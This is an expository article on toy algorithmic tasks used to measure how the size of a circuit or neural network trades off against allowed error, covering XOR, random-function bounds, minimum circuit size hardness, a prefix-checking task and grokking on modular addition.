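# Toy algorithmic tasks for measuring circuit size and error in neural networks

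## What circuit size at an allowed error means

Circuit complexity is the branch of theoretical computer science that studies how many elementary operations are needed to compute a function. The function typically answers a yes-or-no question about a string of bits, and the operations are logic gates such as AND, OR and NOT, so circuit size is measured in gates. A trained neural network also computes its output from many small operations, so researchers ask how many neurons or parameters it needs for a given ability, and how far that number drops if the network may make some mistakes.

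The question is hard even to state for a network that recognises cats, because nobody can write down the right answer for every possible picture. Much of the work therefore uses toy algorithmic tasks, such as sorting a short list, adding two numbers, keeping a running total, or checking whether a string begins with one of a set of prefixes.

### Gates and neurons

In the post *The generalization phase diagram*, Dmitry Vaintrob distinguishes tasks from programs. A *task* specifies the correct output for every input, but not how to compute it. A *program* is one way of computing that output. For example, sorting is a task, and bubble sort is a program for it.

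A *circuit* is a very simple kind of program, a network of elementary operations with no loops. Interpretability researchers also use the word for the part of a trained neural network that performs one identifiable computation. A small example is a circuit that computes exclusive or (XOR), which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two input bits is 1.

```
As logic gates:

x1 ──┬── OR ──────────── AND ── output
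x2 ──┤                    │
     └── AND ── NOT ──────┘

As threshold units:

x1 ──┬── [sum ≥ 1] ── ×(+1) ── [sum ≥ 1] ── output
x2 ──┤                             │
     └── [sum ≥ 2] ── ×(−1) ───────┘
```

Both inputs feed both branches. The upper branch checks whether at least one input is 1, the lower branch checks whether both are, and the output is 1 when only the first check succeeds. A threshold unit is a crude neuron that outputs 1 if the sum of its weighted inputs reaches a set level. Many modern networks instead use ReLU units, which output the sum itself when it is positive and 0 otherwise. Two ReLU units can also compute XOR, as max(0, x₁ + x₂) − 2·max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1).

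The *size* of a Boolean circuit is its number of gates, and its *depth* is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives these as the primary measures of a circuit. The gate version of XOR has size 4 and depth 3. The threshold version has three neurons, or nine parameters if we count its six weights and three thresholds.

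These numbers depend on the kind of circuit allowed. The textbook chapter *Circuit Complexity* classifies circuits by their basis, meaning the set of permitted gates, and by how many wires may enter and leave a gate. If the basis includes XOR, the example needs one gate. A size is therefore meaningful only if it is clear what is being counted, and a gate count is not directly comparable with a parameter count.

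There is a general way to convert in at least one direction, from circuits to neural networks. *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning* (Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart, 2025) replaces each gate of a circuit with a small ReLU network that computes the same function, so the number of neurons grows in proportion to the number of gates and the wiring keeps roughly its shape. This shows that a network of about that size exists, but a smaller one may also exist, like the three threshold units above.

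### Three ways to measure error

For yes-or-no outputs, the simplest measure of error is the fraction of inputs the program gets wrong, which is 1 minus its accuracy. For numerical outputs, researchers often use mean squared error, the average squared difference between the output and the correct answer. Language models and classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. A network that outputs 1/2 for every XOR input has a mean squared error of 1/4 and a cross-entropy of 1 bit. Rounding all its outputs to 0, or all of them to 1, makes it wrong on half the inputs.

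The measures are related but not interchangeable. Take a classifier that is wrong on a fraction δ of inputs and attaches the same, well-chosen confidence to every answer. Its cross-entropy works out to the binary entropy

H(δ) = −δ log₂ δ − (1 − δ) log₂(1 − δ).

At δ = 0.01 this is about 0.08 bits, eight times the fraction of wrong answers. Vaintrob treats the two measures as equivalent up to a logarithmic factor when accuracy is high. That is reasonable for describing the shape of a curve but too loose for comparing two particular networks.

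All three are averages, so they can hide large errors on a few inputs. Yuan and colleagues distinguish average error from worst-case error and describe networks that are exact on most inputs but badly wrong on rare ones, such as sums where a carry runs through many digits.

### The size-error curve

The *error tolerance* ε is the largest error at which a circuit still counts as solving a task. For a given task, kind of circuit and measure of error, N(ε) is the size of the smallest circuit whose error is at most ε. For XOR, with AND, OR and NOT each counting as one gate, one can work out N(ε) by hand for every ε.

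| Fraction of inputs allowed to be wrong | Smallest circuit | N(ε) |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1/4 | The four-gate circuit above | 4 |
| From 1/4 to just under 1/2 | A single OR gate, wrong only when both inputs are 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 or more | A bare wire from x₁ to the output | 0 |

N(ε) never increases as ε grows. Any circuit that is wrong on at most 1 per cent of inputs is also wrong on at most 5 per cent, so raising ε keeps every circuit that already qualified and may add smaller ones.

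Vaintrob calls this curve the precision-complexity phase diagram. "Precision" here refers to error tolerance, whereas *numerical precision* is the number of bits used to store each weight and activation. The threshold network for XOR needs only the weights 1 and −1 and makes no errors, while a network with 64-bit weights can be wrong on every input. Numerical precision does matter when size is measured by the number of parameters, because a single parameter with unlimited digits could hold an entire table of answers. A parameter count is therefore informative only alongside a limit on bits per parameter.

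N(ε) is often too hard to determine, and published numbers for "the smallest network" are of three kinds. One is a proved minimum, which comes with an argument that nothing smaller works. The argument for XOR is short. AND and OR gates alone can never turn an output off when an input turns on, so the circuit needs a NOT, and none of the few ways to wire a NOT to two other gates computes XOR. For larger functions, people use computers. *4-input 2-output Boolean circuits*, on cp4space, reports that in 2005 Donald Knuth found the minimum number of two-input gates needed for each of the 2³² functions of five bits, not counting NOT gates. There are 2⁶⁴ functions of six bits, which is too many to list in practice.

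The smallest solution built by hand and the smallest found by training are both only upper bounds on the minimum size. Training sometimes finds a smaller solution by using a trick the human designer missed, but more often it does worse. The *learnability gap* is the difference in size between the smallest network that can represent a solution and the smallest that training finds. Vaintrob gives parity (deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s) as the extreme case, because it has an efficient circuit that gradient-based training does not find in any reasonable time.

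### The curve of a random function

The curve of a task with no structure helps show what is unusual about a structured task. Tossing a coin to set the correct answer for each of the 2ⁿ possible n-bit inputs produces a task with no structure.

Claude Shannon used a counting argument in 1949 to show that almost every such table needs a circuit of about 2ⁿ/n gates. There are 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible tables. Describing a circuit with s gates means listing each gate's type and the two places its inputs come from, which takes about 2 log₂ s bits per gate. The order of the list is irrelevant, which saves about log₂ s bits per gate, so there are roughly 2 to the power s log₂ s different circuits. Each circuit computes one table, so covering most tables requires s log₂ s to be about 2ⁿ, which gives s ≈ 2ⁿ/n.

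In 1965 Oleg Lupanov proved the matching upper bound. *Circuit Complexity and the Polytime Hierarchy* (Beame and Sabharwal, 2004) states that most functions of n bits need at least 2ⁿ/n gates and that every such function can be computed with 2ⁿ/n gates, up to corrections that become negligible relative to 2ⁿ/n as n grows. For a random function, the proved minimum and the best construction therefore agree to leading order, which is rare.

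What happens if a fraction δ of the rows may be wrong? A single circuit now serves for its own table and also for every table that differs from it in at most δ·2ⁿ rows. For δ below one half, there are about 2 to the power H(δ)·2ⁿ of those, with H the binary entropy from before. Each circuit covers that many more tables, so fewer circuits suffice, and the same count gives

s ≈ (1 − H(δ)) · 2ⁿ/n.

| Fraction wrong, δ | 1 − H(δ) | Gates for a random 20-bit function |
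|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 52,400 |
| 0.01 | 0.92 | 48,200 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 27,800 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 9,900 |
| 0.4 | 0.03 | 1,500 |

At δ = 0.5 the formula gives zero, as it should, because a constant output already gets about half of the rows right. The gate numbers include only the leading terms, so they are useful for comparing rows but not for building a circuit.

Pippenger (1976), in *Information Theory and the Complexity of Boolean Functions*, proved a more general version. Suppose a fraction d of the table's rows are blank, so any answer will do there, a fraction p of the filled rows are 1s, and a fraction e of the filled rows may be wrong. The number of gates needed is then the count for an arbitrary full table multiplied by (1 − d)[H(p) − H(e)]. With no blanks and equally many 0s and 1s, this factor is 1 − H(e) again. If only a tenth of the filled rows are 1s and a tenth may be wrong,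 the factor is zero, as expected, since a circuit that always outputs 0 is good enough.

In information theory, 1 − H(δ) is the least number of bits per toss needed to transmit a long series of coin tosses if a fraction δ of them may arrive wrong. The graph of this minimum against the permitted error is called the *rate-distortion curve*. A circuit is in effect a compressed description of its own table, so for a random function N(ε) is the rate-distortion curve of a coin, scaled up by 2ⁿ/n. A commenter on Vaintrob's post pointed out that the phase diagram is an instance of rate-distortion theory. The analogy is looser for a structured task, because the classical theory concerns the average message from a random source, whereas N(ε) concerns one particular table.

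The random function's error falls smoothly as gates are added. Going from guessing to 40 per cent wrong takes about 1,500 gates, going from 1 per cent to zero takes over 4,000, and at no point does a small number of extra gates remove a large share of the errors. Structured tasks are interesting because their curves look different. The truth table for parity of 20 bits is as long as the random function's and has equal numbers of 0s and 1s, but a chain of nineteen XOR circuits computes parity without error in 76 gates.

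### Memorising and generalising

A *memorising circuit* stores the answers to individual inputs and helps only on those inputs, while a *generalising circuit* computes a rule, so it also helps on inputs that never appeared in training. A random function has no rule to find, so every circuit for it memorises, with more or less compression.

The usual test for memorising compares performance on training data with performance on fresh data. Vaintrob considers this too blunt and gives the example of French verbs. Regular verbs follow a rule, while irregular ones have to be learned one by one. But any large collection of French has about the same share of irregular verbs in its training half as in its test half, so comparing performance on the two halves can't separate the rule from the memorised exceptions. Vaintrob proposes comparing *circuit efficiency* instead, which is the reduction in error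 per unit of a circuit's size. A programmer short of memory would keep the routine for regular verbs and drop the exceptions, because the routine reduces error more for its size.

XOR is a small example of this calculation. The OR gate alone reduces the error from 1/2 to 1/4, an efficiency of 1/4 per gate. The other three gates together remove the remaining 1/4, an efficiency of 1/12 per gate.

When the researcher measures error on a sample of D inputs instead of all of them, the curve shows only rules above a minimum efficiency. A circuit can always lower the measured error by 1/D by memorising one more sampled answer, which increases its size by a roughly constant amount. Memorising is therefore more efficient than any rule with an efficiency below about 1/D, so even good rules below that level don't appear on the curve.

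This picture assumes that a network divides into separate circuits, each with its own size and its own effect on the error. Vaintrob concedes that this division breaks down even in simple cases. Statements about which circuit appears at which ε depend on the assumption, but N(ε) does not, because its definition uses only the size and error of the whole program.

### How hard the minimum is to compute

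Two of the sources seem to disagree about how hard it is for a computer to find the smallest circuit when the whole table of answers is available. Vaintrob describes the measurement as NP-hard in general, while Jacot (2026), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, writes that nobody knows whether the *minimum circuit size problem* is NP-complete.

A problem belongs to the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. It is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield fast methods for everything in NP, and NP-complete if it is both in NP and NP-hard. In the minimum circuit size problem, the input is the full table of a function with one output bit, together with a number s, and the task is to decide whether some circuit with at most s gates computes the function exactly. A computer can quickly check a proposed circuit against the table, so the problem is in NP.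 It is not known whether the problem is NP-hard. Goldberg, Juvekar and Kabanets (2026) report in *Non-Levin NP-Hardness of Implicit MCSP and PAC Learning under Few Assumptions* that all attempts to prove it have failed since at least the 1970s.

Neighbouring problems have given way. Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved hardness for partial functions, where some rows of the table are blank and the circuit may do as it likes there. Complexity theorists have also proved it for functions with several output bits, which is the form that addition and sorting take. (Both proofs use randomised reductions, translations between problems that toss coins, so strictly a fast method would yield fast randomised methods for NP.)

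Hirahara also proved that the variant most relevant here is NP-hard under randomised reductions. Given a full table, a size s and a fraction δ, the problem is to decide whether some circuit of size s is wrong on at most a fraction δ of the inputs, which is the same as deciding whether N(δ) is at most s. The proof starts from a partial function and fills the blanks with coin tosses. No small circuit can predict the tosses noticeably better than chance, so any advantage it has over guessing must come from the rows that were already defined.

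Computing the size-error curve for arbitrary tables and arbitrary tolerances is NP-hard, but it is unknown whether computing its endpoint N(0) is NP-hard for a single output bit. In Hirahara's proof of the first result, the tolerance is always at least 3/8, where a circuit does only somewhat better than guessing. The proof leaves open how hard the curve is to compute at the small error rates people want from a trained network.

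Few specialists expect the minimum circuit size problem to be easy. Goldberg and colleagues note that no fast algorithm solves it if one-way functions exist, as nearly all of cryptography assumes. In *SAT Reduces to the Minimum Circuit Size Problem with a Random Oracle*, Ilango offers what he considers the strongest evidence yet that the problem is NP-complete. According to *On the (Non) NP-Hardness of Computing Circuit Complexity* (2015), proving it NP-hard under ordinary polynomial-time reductions would also prove that the complexity classes EXP and ZPP are different, which has been an open problem for decades. This helps explain why there is no proof yet.

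In practice, the known general methods are not much better than trying every circuit, and the counting estimate above already gives around 2⁸⁶ circuits with twenty gates. But NP-hardness applies to methods that must work for every table, so it does not rule out proving the minimum for a particular task with a convenient structure.

### What small tasks offer

Toy tasks such as sorting, addition and parity are useful in large part because they have well-studied algorithms. A researcher can write down a small correct circuit before training a network, then see how close training comes to it. Without that circuit, the researcher couldn't tell whether a trained network is large because the task requires it or because the training was poor.

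The correct answer is also easy to compute for any input, and when there are few enough inputs, the researcher can test them all and measure the error exactly. Twenty bits give about a million inputs, which a small network can process in moments. Other toy tasks have too many inputs to test exhaustively. For example, there are 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers, so the error of a network that adds them has to be estimated from a sample. A network that gets 10,000 random sums right may still be wrong on up to about 3 in every 10,000 (at the usual 95 per cent confidence). If those errors occur on sums with long chains of carries, a random sample will seldom include one.

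## Checking prefixes in a string

The error of a circuit approximating a random function falls smoothly as the circuit grows, while a tiny circuit can compute parity exactly. In *The generalization phase diagram*, Vaintrob constructs a task between these two cases, with a size-error curve that can be derived on paper. The task, which he calls "prefix-sorting" although it involves no sorting, is to check whether a string begins with one of a fixed set of prefixes.

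Size here means the number of prefixes a program stores, except in the later discussion of gates and parameters. The sizes all come from hand-built programs or counting arguments, not from training.

### The task and its steps

An input is a string of 10 letters from an alphabet of n letters, so there are n¹⁰ possible inputs. For each length k from 1 to 10, the task marks nᵏ⁻¹ random prefixes of that length, skipping any that begin with a shorter marked prefix. With n = 100, this marks one letter, 100 pairs, 10,000 triples and so on, up to 10¹⁸ complete strings. The correct answer is 1 if the input starts with a marked prefix and 0 otherwise.

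The marked prefixes of each length account for the same share of the 1s. Fixing the first k letters leaves n¹⁰⁻ᵏ ways to finish the string, so one k-letter prefix covers a fraction n⁻ᵏ of all inputs. The nᵏ⁻¹ marked prefixes of that length therefore cover nᵏ⁻¹ · n⁻ᵏ = 1/n. No string starts with two marked prefixes, so the ten lengths together cover 10/n of all inputs.

The simplest program always outputs 0 and is wrong on 10/n of the inputs. (Vaintrob asks for n above 20, which keeps this below one half. With a smaller alphabet, always answering 1 would do better.) Storing the single marked letter brings the error down to 9/n. In general, a program that stores the first j classes has an error of (10 − j)/n and needs

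1 + n + n² + … + nʲ⁻¹ = (nʲ − 1)/(n − 1)

entries, which is close to nʲ⁻¹ when n is large. For n = 100 the numbers are as follows.

| Longest prefixes stored | Entries in the list | Fraction of inputs wrong | Error removed by one entry of this length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.10 | – |
| 1 letter | 1 | 0.09 | 10⁻² |
| 2 letters | 101 | 0.08 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 letters | 10,101 | 0.07 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 4 letters | 1,010,101 | 0.06 | 10⁻⁸ |
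| 10 letters | about 10¹⁸ | 0 | 10⁻²⁰ |

The last class removes exactly as much error as the first and takes 10¹⁸ times as many entries. (Vaintrob counts ten programs, the last of them free of error. His definition of the task gives eleven, from no classes stored to all ten.)

These points suggest a staircase, but a program can also store part of a class. Starting from the 101 entries for one and two letters, each three-letter entry removes another 10⁻⁶. Adding 5,000 of them, half the class, gives 5,101 entries and an error of 0.075. Between two neighbouring rows of the table the error therefore falls in a straight line. For an error ε between (9 − j)/n and (10 − j)/n, the shortest list has

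(nʲ − 1)/(n − 1) + nʲ⁺¹ · ((10 − j)/n − ε)

entries. The line changes slope at the end of each class, where removing the same amount of error suddenly takes n times as many entries.

Size varies so much in this task that Vaintrob plots it on a logarithmic scale, which turns the straight lines into arcs. The first thousand three-letter entries and the last thousand each reduce error by 0.001, but the first thousand make the list about eleven times as long, from 101 entries to 1,101, while the last thousand lengthen it by only 11 per cent.

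Vaintrob compares the corners to phase transitions, such as vapour turning to liquid once pressure makes liquid the more favourable state. A program could cover the marked pair "ab" by storing every triple that starts with "ab", but it would need n entries instead of one to give the same answers. Because N(ε) counts only the smallest program, the curve switches to the shorter description as soon as one exists.

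### Which entries to keep

Circuit efficiency is the reduction in error per unit of size. A k-letter entry removes n⁻ᵏ of error and takes one place in the list, so its efficiency is n⁻ᵏ. Marked prefixes never overlap, so the reductions in error from different entries add. A program with room for m entries therefore minimizes error by listing the m most efficient ones, which are the shortest marked prefixes.

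Including an unmarked prefix would improve a list only if most strings beginning with that prefix had the answer 1. With n = 100, about one in a hundred of the prefix's one-letter extensions is marked on average, and forty or more would need to be marked. Such a prefix is so unlikely that we can ignore the possibility, even with 10¹⁸ prefixes to choose from.

The order stays the same when n is above 20, even though longer prefixes take more space to write down. Each extra letter divides the gain by n, while a ten-letter entry takes at most about ten times the space of a one-letter entry.

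Another way to choose the program is to set an *efficiency cutoff* and keep every entry above it. For n = 100, a cutoff of 10⁻⁵ keeps the single letter and the pairs, and lowering it to 10⁻⁷ adds the triples. Entries of the same length have the same efficiency, so a cutoff keeps or drops them together, and lowering it moves the program from one corner of the curve to the next.

Vaintrob uses this ordering to define how general a behaviour is, on a scale from memorising to generalising. Every entry in the list is a stored fact, but a pair is more general than a triple in the sense that it applies to 100 times as many inputs.

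### When the error comes from a sample

With n = 100 there are 10²⁰ possible strings, too many to test a program on all of them. If a researcher instead measures error on D random strings, storing one complete sampled string whose answer is 1 reduces the measured error by 1/D, while storing a marked k-letter prefix still reduces it by about n⁻ᵏ. The prefix is the better choice only if D is larger than nᵏ.

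If D = n³, the sample has a million strings. About 100,000 have the answer 1, with roughly 10,000 from each class. The single marked letter covers about 10,000 sampled strings and each marked pair covers about 100, so these are well worth storing. A marked triple covers one sampled string on average, so storing it helps about as much as storing that string. Only about one in a hundred marked four-letter prefixes covers any sampled string, so from four letters upwards it is better to memorise the strings themselves.

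The measured curve therefore follows the true one as far as the pairs and then departs from it. Roughly 75,000 more entries, nearly all of them individual strings, bring the measured error to zero, but the resulting program is still wrong on more than 7 per cent of fresh strings. Removing that error would take about 10¹⁸ entries.

Vaintrob calls this floor the "infrared catastrophe". The name comes from physics, where phenomena that are clear at high energy can become lost in noise at low energy. Here, efficiency corresponds to energy. Each further class of prefixes takes n times as much data to detect.

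The sample also lacks the information a learner would need to find the longer prefixes. If a two-letter prefix is marked, about 100 sampled strings begin with it and all have the answer 1, which is strong evidence that it is marked. But if a string has the answer 1 and no other sampled string shares its first three letters, the marked prefix could be any length from three to ten, and even a learner with unlimited memory could not tell which.

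Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) found a similar threshold in experiments on trained networks. Their paper, *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, is about *grokking*, where a network fits its training data early but generalises to new data only after much more training. They define a circuit's efficiency differently, as the size of the logits it produces (the scores that a classifier turns into probabilities) for a given overall size of its weights. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, favours circuits that are efficient in this sense.

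A memorising circuit has to change for nearly every new example, so Varma and colleagues expected it to become less efficient as the dataset grows, while a generalising circuit's efficiency stays the same. At some critical dataset size, the two circuits would be equally efficient. To test this, they took a network that already generalised and trained it further on a dataset well below the critical size. Its accuracy on new data collapsed, which they call "ungrokking". Near the critical size, some networks improved late but only partly, and one reached 83 per cent accuracy on test data.

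In the prefix task, the efficiency of memorising a string also falls as 1/D, and nᵏ is the critical dataset size for k-letter prefixes. If the finding carried over, a network trained on ever larger samples would gain accuracy in steps of about 1/n, one around each power of n. This is a guess by analogy, since the number of stored entries and the size of the weights are different quantities. The long delay of grokking may not carry over either, because in Varma and colleagues' account it occurs only if the network learns the generalising circuit more slowly than the memorising one. A short prefix appears in more examples than a long one, so there is no obvious reason for the network to learn it later.

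### Whether the sizes are right

The sizes so far are lengths of lists, but a cleverly designed circuit might not need a list. Vaintrob asks readers to trust that the true complexities match these counts up to logarithmic factors, under suitable assumptions about the architecture. He gives no proof, but a counting argument provides most of one for Boolean circuits.

Seven bits are enough to encode one of 100 letters, so comparing the input with a k-letter prefix takes about 7k gates, including the OR gate that joins the result to the others. This gives an upper bound of about 1,400 gates for the list of 101 entries and about 210,000 for the list of 10,101.

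For zero error, the lower bound is derived as it was for the random function. Excluding strings already covered by the shorter classes leaves 9.1 × 10¹⁹ complete strings, of which 10¹⁸ are marked. Specifying which ones takes about 8 bits per marked string, or 8 × 10¹⁸ bits in total. The shorter classes add only about 1 per cent to that total, so there are roughly 2^(8 × 10¹⁸) different tasks. By the same circuit-counting argument as before, most of these tasks each require about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ gates.

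Pippenger's formula from the previous section gives an upper bound. Ten letters of seven bits each make a table of 2⁷⁰ rows. Of these, 10²⁰ correspond to real strings, and a tenth of those are 1s. The remaining rows are blank. Counting only leading terms, the formula gives about 7 × 10¹⁷ gates, five times the lower bound. Both bounds are below the 10¹⁸ entries of the full list because the wiring of a single gate in a circuit this large can encode more than 50 bits.

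The rest of the curve needs another argument, since a circuit might reach an intermediate error without using the short prefixes. For this argument, we fix a circuit first and then draw the marked prefixes.

1. To beat the program that always answers 0, more than half of the circuit's 1s must be correct. Only 10/n of the inputs have the answer 1, so the circuit outputs 1 on less than 20/n of them.
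2. Suppose the circuit also beats the list of the first j − 1 classes by at least 1/(2n). Those classes cover only (j − 1)/n of the inputs. The circuit must therefore output 1 on at least 1/(2n) of the inputs that belong to class j or to longer prefixes.
3. There are at most ten such classes, so in at least one of them the circuit gets a twentieth or more of the strings right.
4. That class has at least nʲ⁻¹ prefixes, drawn without regard to the circuit. On average only about 20/n of the strings under such a prefix fall among the circuit's 1s. When n is large, the chance that a twentieth do so across the whole class is at most about 1 in n to the power c · nʲ⁻¹, for some constant c.

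Each circuit can therefore work for only that tiny fraction of the possible tasks, so covering most of them takes at least n to the power c · nʲ⁻¹ circuits. Comparing this with the number of circuits of size s shows that s must be at least a constant times nʲ⁻¹, which is about the length of the list. Vaintrob's claim thus holds for Boolean circuits, up to logarithmic factors, for nearly every draw of the prefixes. However, the constants are poor. 1/20 is much larger than 20/n only when n is well above 400, so for n = 100 the argument supports the shape of the middle of the curve but not the particular numbers.

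For neural networks, the lower bound requires a limit on numerical precision, which Vaintrob adds in a footnote. If each of W parameters has b bits, a fixed architecture can compute at most 2^(bW) functions, so the same counting argument applies.

The upper bound depends on how the network receives its letters. One threshold unit can check one prefix, so the list of 10,101 entries fits into a network with that many hidden neurons and one output neuron. If each letter is encoded as seven bits, the network has about 230,000 parameters counting only the connections it uses, or about 730,000 if every neuron connects to every input. A common alternative gives each letter of the alphabet its own input at each of the ten positions, and a fully connected network then has about 10 million parameters. The largest count is 44 times the smallest, and for large n the last design multiplies the parameter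 count by about n, as much as a whole class of prefixes does. The "appropriate assumptions" about architecture therefore matter a good deal. A more efficient network could also use each neuron to check several prefixes, and the exact minimum size for networks remains unproved.

### What training would do

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains a network on this task, so the learnability gap and the order in which a network would learn the classes are unknown.

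A smaller version would be easy to run, since four-letter strings over a 30-letter alphabet give only 810,000 inputs, all of which could be tested. The four classes would contain 1, 30, 900 and 27,000 marked prefixes. A program that always answers 0 would be wrong on 13.3 per cent of the inputs, and handling each class correctly would reduce the error by 3.3 percentage points. One could train networks of increasing size and check whether the curve of error against size bends where predicted.

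In *Memorization-generalization in practice*, Vaintrob describes a way to look for the same levels inside a single trained network. A sampling algorithm adds noise to the weights, and a temperature sets roughly how much extra loss to allow. According to Vaintrob, the noise disables the least efficient circuits first. As the temperature rises, the measured learning coefficient (an estimate of the effective number of parameters) should stay flat for a while and then jump at each transition from one level of efficiency to the next. In the prefix task, the levels should be about a factor of n apart, down to the floor at 1/D. Vaintrob says that in his experience such sampling gives the expected results on toy models where these are known, but he reports no measurement for this task.

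A trained network might also depart from the curve because its circuits interfere with one another. Changing a shared weight can affect many answers, whereas adding an entry to a list leaves the other answers unchanged. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) analyses a simple case. Most training labels in the model follow one rule, based on which side of a plane a point lies. The rest are random, so the learner has to memorise them.

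Farné and colleagues calculate the errors for kernel regression, a method that predicts from weighted similarities to the training examples. With a weak enough penalty on large weights, all the nonlinear versions they consider can memorise every label. But a stronger penalty often improves accuracy on the rule and worsens recall of the random labels. Only a restricted set of similarity measures achieves both the best accuracy on the rule and perfect recall. In experiments with images, this trade-off was much weaker for deep networks that learned their own features. The prefix curve doesn't include such a trade-off, because exceptions stored in a list take up space but don't make the rule less accurate.

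Vaintrob doubts that real tasks have a curve of this shape, in which the error falls by a fixed amount, 1/n, each time the size grows by a factor of n. Measurements on text suggest a power law, where the error would fall by a fixed proportion instead. One could change the task to match, for instance by making each class cover half as many inputs as the one before, but he chose equal classes because they are easier to write down. He expects the curve for a large language model to mix many overlapping behaviours, probably millions, with no visible corner for any one of them.

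His other reservation is that the solutions are too easy to find. Every class in the prefix task is a lookup table, and moving from triples to pairs only means reading fewer letters. He argues that in most real tasks, the general method is a more complex circuit than any single memorised answer, and finding it takes some insight. Parity is his extreme example. The prefix task requires no such insight, so even if a network followed the predicted curve closely, that wouldn't show whether training can find a rule that is more than a shorter lookup table.

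## Adding two numbers modulo a prime

Networks trained on modular addition learn a rule that is more than a shortened table. The sum of two numbers modulo p is the remainder after dividing their ordinary sum by p. A clock adds modulo 12, so five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. Researchers usually choose a prime p, such as 53 or 113, and let both inputs run from 0 to p − 1. That makes p² possible input pairs, or 2,809 for p = 53, so they can test a network on all of them.

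If the numbers are in binary, a small circuit of gates can add them with carries and subtract p if the sum is p or more. The networks in these experiments instead receive each number as a separate symbol, with nothing to show that 7 comes after 6. A network therefore needs some parameters for every symbol, so its size grows at least in proportion to p. Most of the sizes below are effective numbers of parameters estimated in trained networks, and none is a proved minimum.

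### Storing answers or going round a circle

A network can solve the task by storing answers. Because a + b equals b + a, a full table for p = 53 needs only 1,431 entries.

The other kind of solution places the numbers around a circle. Pick a whole number k between 1 and p − 1, called the frequency, and give the number a the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p. Adding the angles of a and b gives the angle of a + b. The remainder takes care of itself, because subtracting p from the sum turns the angle by k full circles and so changes nothing. A network can hold each angle as a cosine and a sine, which together form a Fourier mode, and combine them with two identities from school trigonometry:

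cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

To score a candidate answer c, the circuit then computes

cos w(a + b) · cos wc + sin w(a + b) · sin wc = cos w(a + b − c).

The score is 1 if c is the right answer and, because p is prime, less than 1 for every other c. With p = 12 and k = 2, the answers 2 and 8 would have the same angle and therefore the same score.

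One frequency is therefore enough to answer every input correctly, but the margin is small. For p = 53, the right answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.993. A classifier would have to multiply its scores by about 650 to make the right answer 99 times as probable as the best wrong one. Using several frequencies widens the margin considerably, because different wrong answers score close to the right one at each frequency. In one of the training runs in *Grokking on modular addition*, published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a network for p = 53 learned the frequencies 2, 9, 20 and 25 at similar strengths. If the four cosines count equally, the right answer scores 4 and the best wrong answer 2.23, so multiplying by about 2.6 has the same effect. The additional frequencies therefore lower the cross-entropy a great deal, even though the first alone already brings the fraction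 of wrong answers to zero.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues discovered this method by working backwards from the weights of a trained network. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), they found three to eight frequencies in small transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

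In later experiments, researchers trained two versions of a one-layer network with p = 59. According to a summary by IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, networks trained on the same data can learn different procedures, depending on their architecture and initial weights. Some use the method above, nicknamed the Clock. Others use the Pizza, which averages the two points on the circle instead of multiplying their coordinates. The midpoint lies on the line at angle w(a + b)/2, which is enough to identify the sum. But its distance from the centre is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, so when the points for a and b are nearly opposite each other, the signal from that frequency is weak and other frequencies have to compensate.

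*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) notes that these results looked like a counterexample to the hope that networks trained on the same task learn the same thing. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that the difference is superficial because both kinds of network carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. Under the exact theorem, for example, a number's remainders after division by 3 and by 4 determine its position on a 12-hour clock. A prime p has no such factors, but a neuron tuned to one frequency responds to numbers that are close together on that frequency's circle. This narrows down the answer, and a few frequencies together identify it. The paper predicts that a network needs on the order of log p such features to separate the right answer clearly from the wrong ones, and reports that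 experiments with different architectures and training settings agree. Clock and Pizza are still different circuits, and whether they count as the same algorithm depends on how much detail the description includes.

### Grokking

Networks often reach the circular solution late, which has made modular addition a common test case for grokking. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on modular arithmetic. In their example, the network answered all the training examples correctly after a few hundred steps but did poorly on new ones until around step 100,000, when it began to generalise.

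Nanda and colleagues found that the generalising circuit grows smoothly despite the jump in accuracy, and keeps strengthening long after training accuracy is perfect. At that stage, a network can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident, which requires larger logits, but weight decay limits the size of the weights. Varma and colleagues argue that this conflict shifts weight from the memorising circuit to the more efficient generalising one.

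To test whether their explanation was sufficient, the researchers built a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, in which training adjusted only how strongly each table counted. One table was right on every example, while the other was right on the training examples and confidently wrong on the rest. When the first table needed smaller weights than the second but was slower to learn, the simulation showed grokking. When the first table needed larger weights, the error on new examples never fell, and when both tables were equally fast to learn, it fell without delay.

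Networks don't always grok, even on this task. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025), Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on 40 per cent of the pairs for p = 53, and 168 grokked. Weight decay can't fully explain grokking, because other researchers have seen it happen without weight decay, although it takes longer and is harder to produce. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their account is therefore incomplete, and guess that gradient descent itself has a bias similar to that of weight decay, but weaker.

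*Learning to grok* (He et al., 2024) extended the task so that the network also has to work out the rule. The network sees examples of z = ax + by modulo p without being told a and b, and then has to supply the next z. Two examples usually determine a and b, since they give two equations in two unknowns. A follow-up on the same task, *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026), therefore scores only the final answer to test whether the network has inferred a and b.

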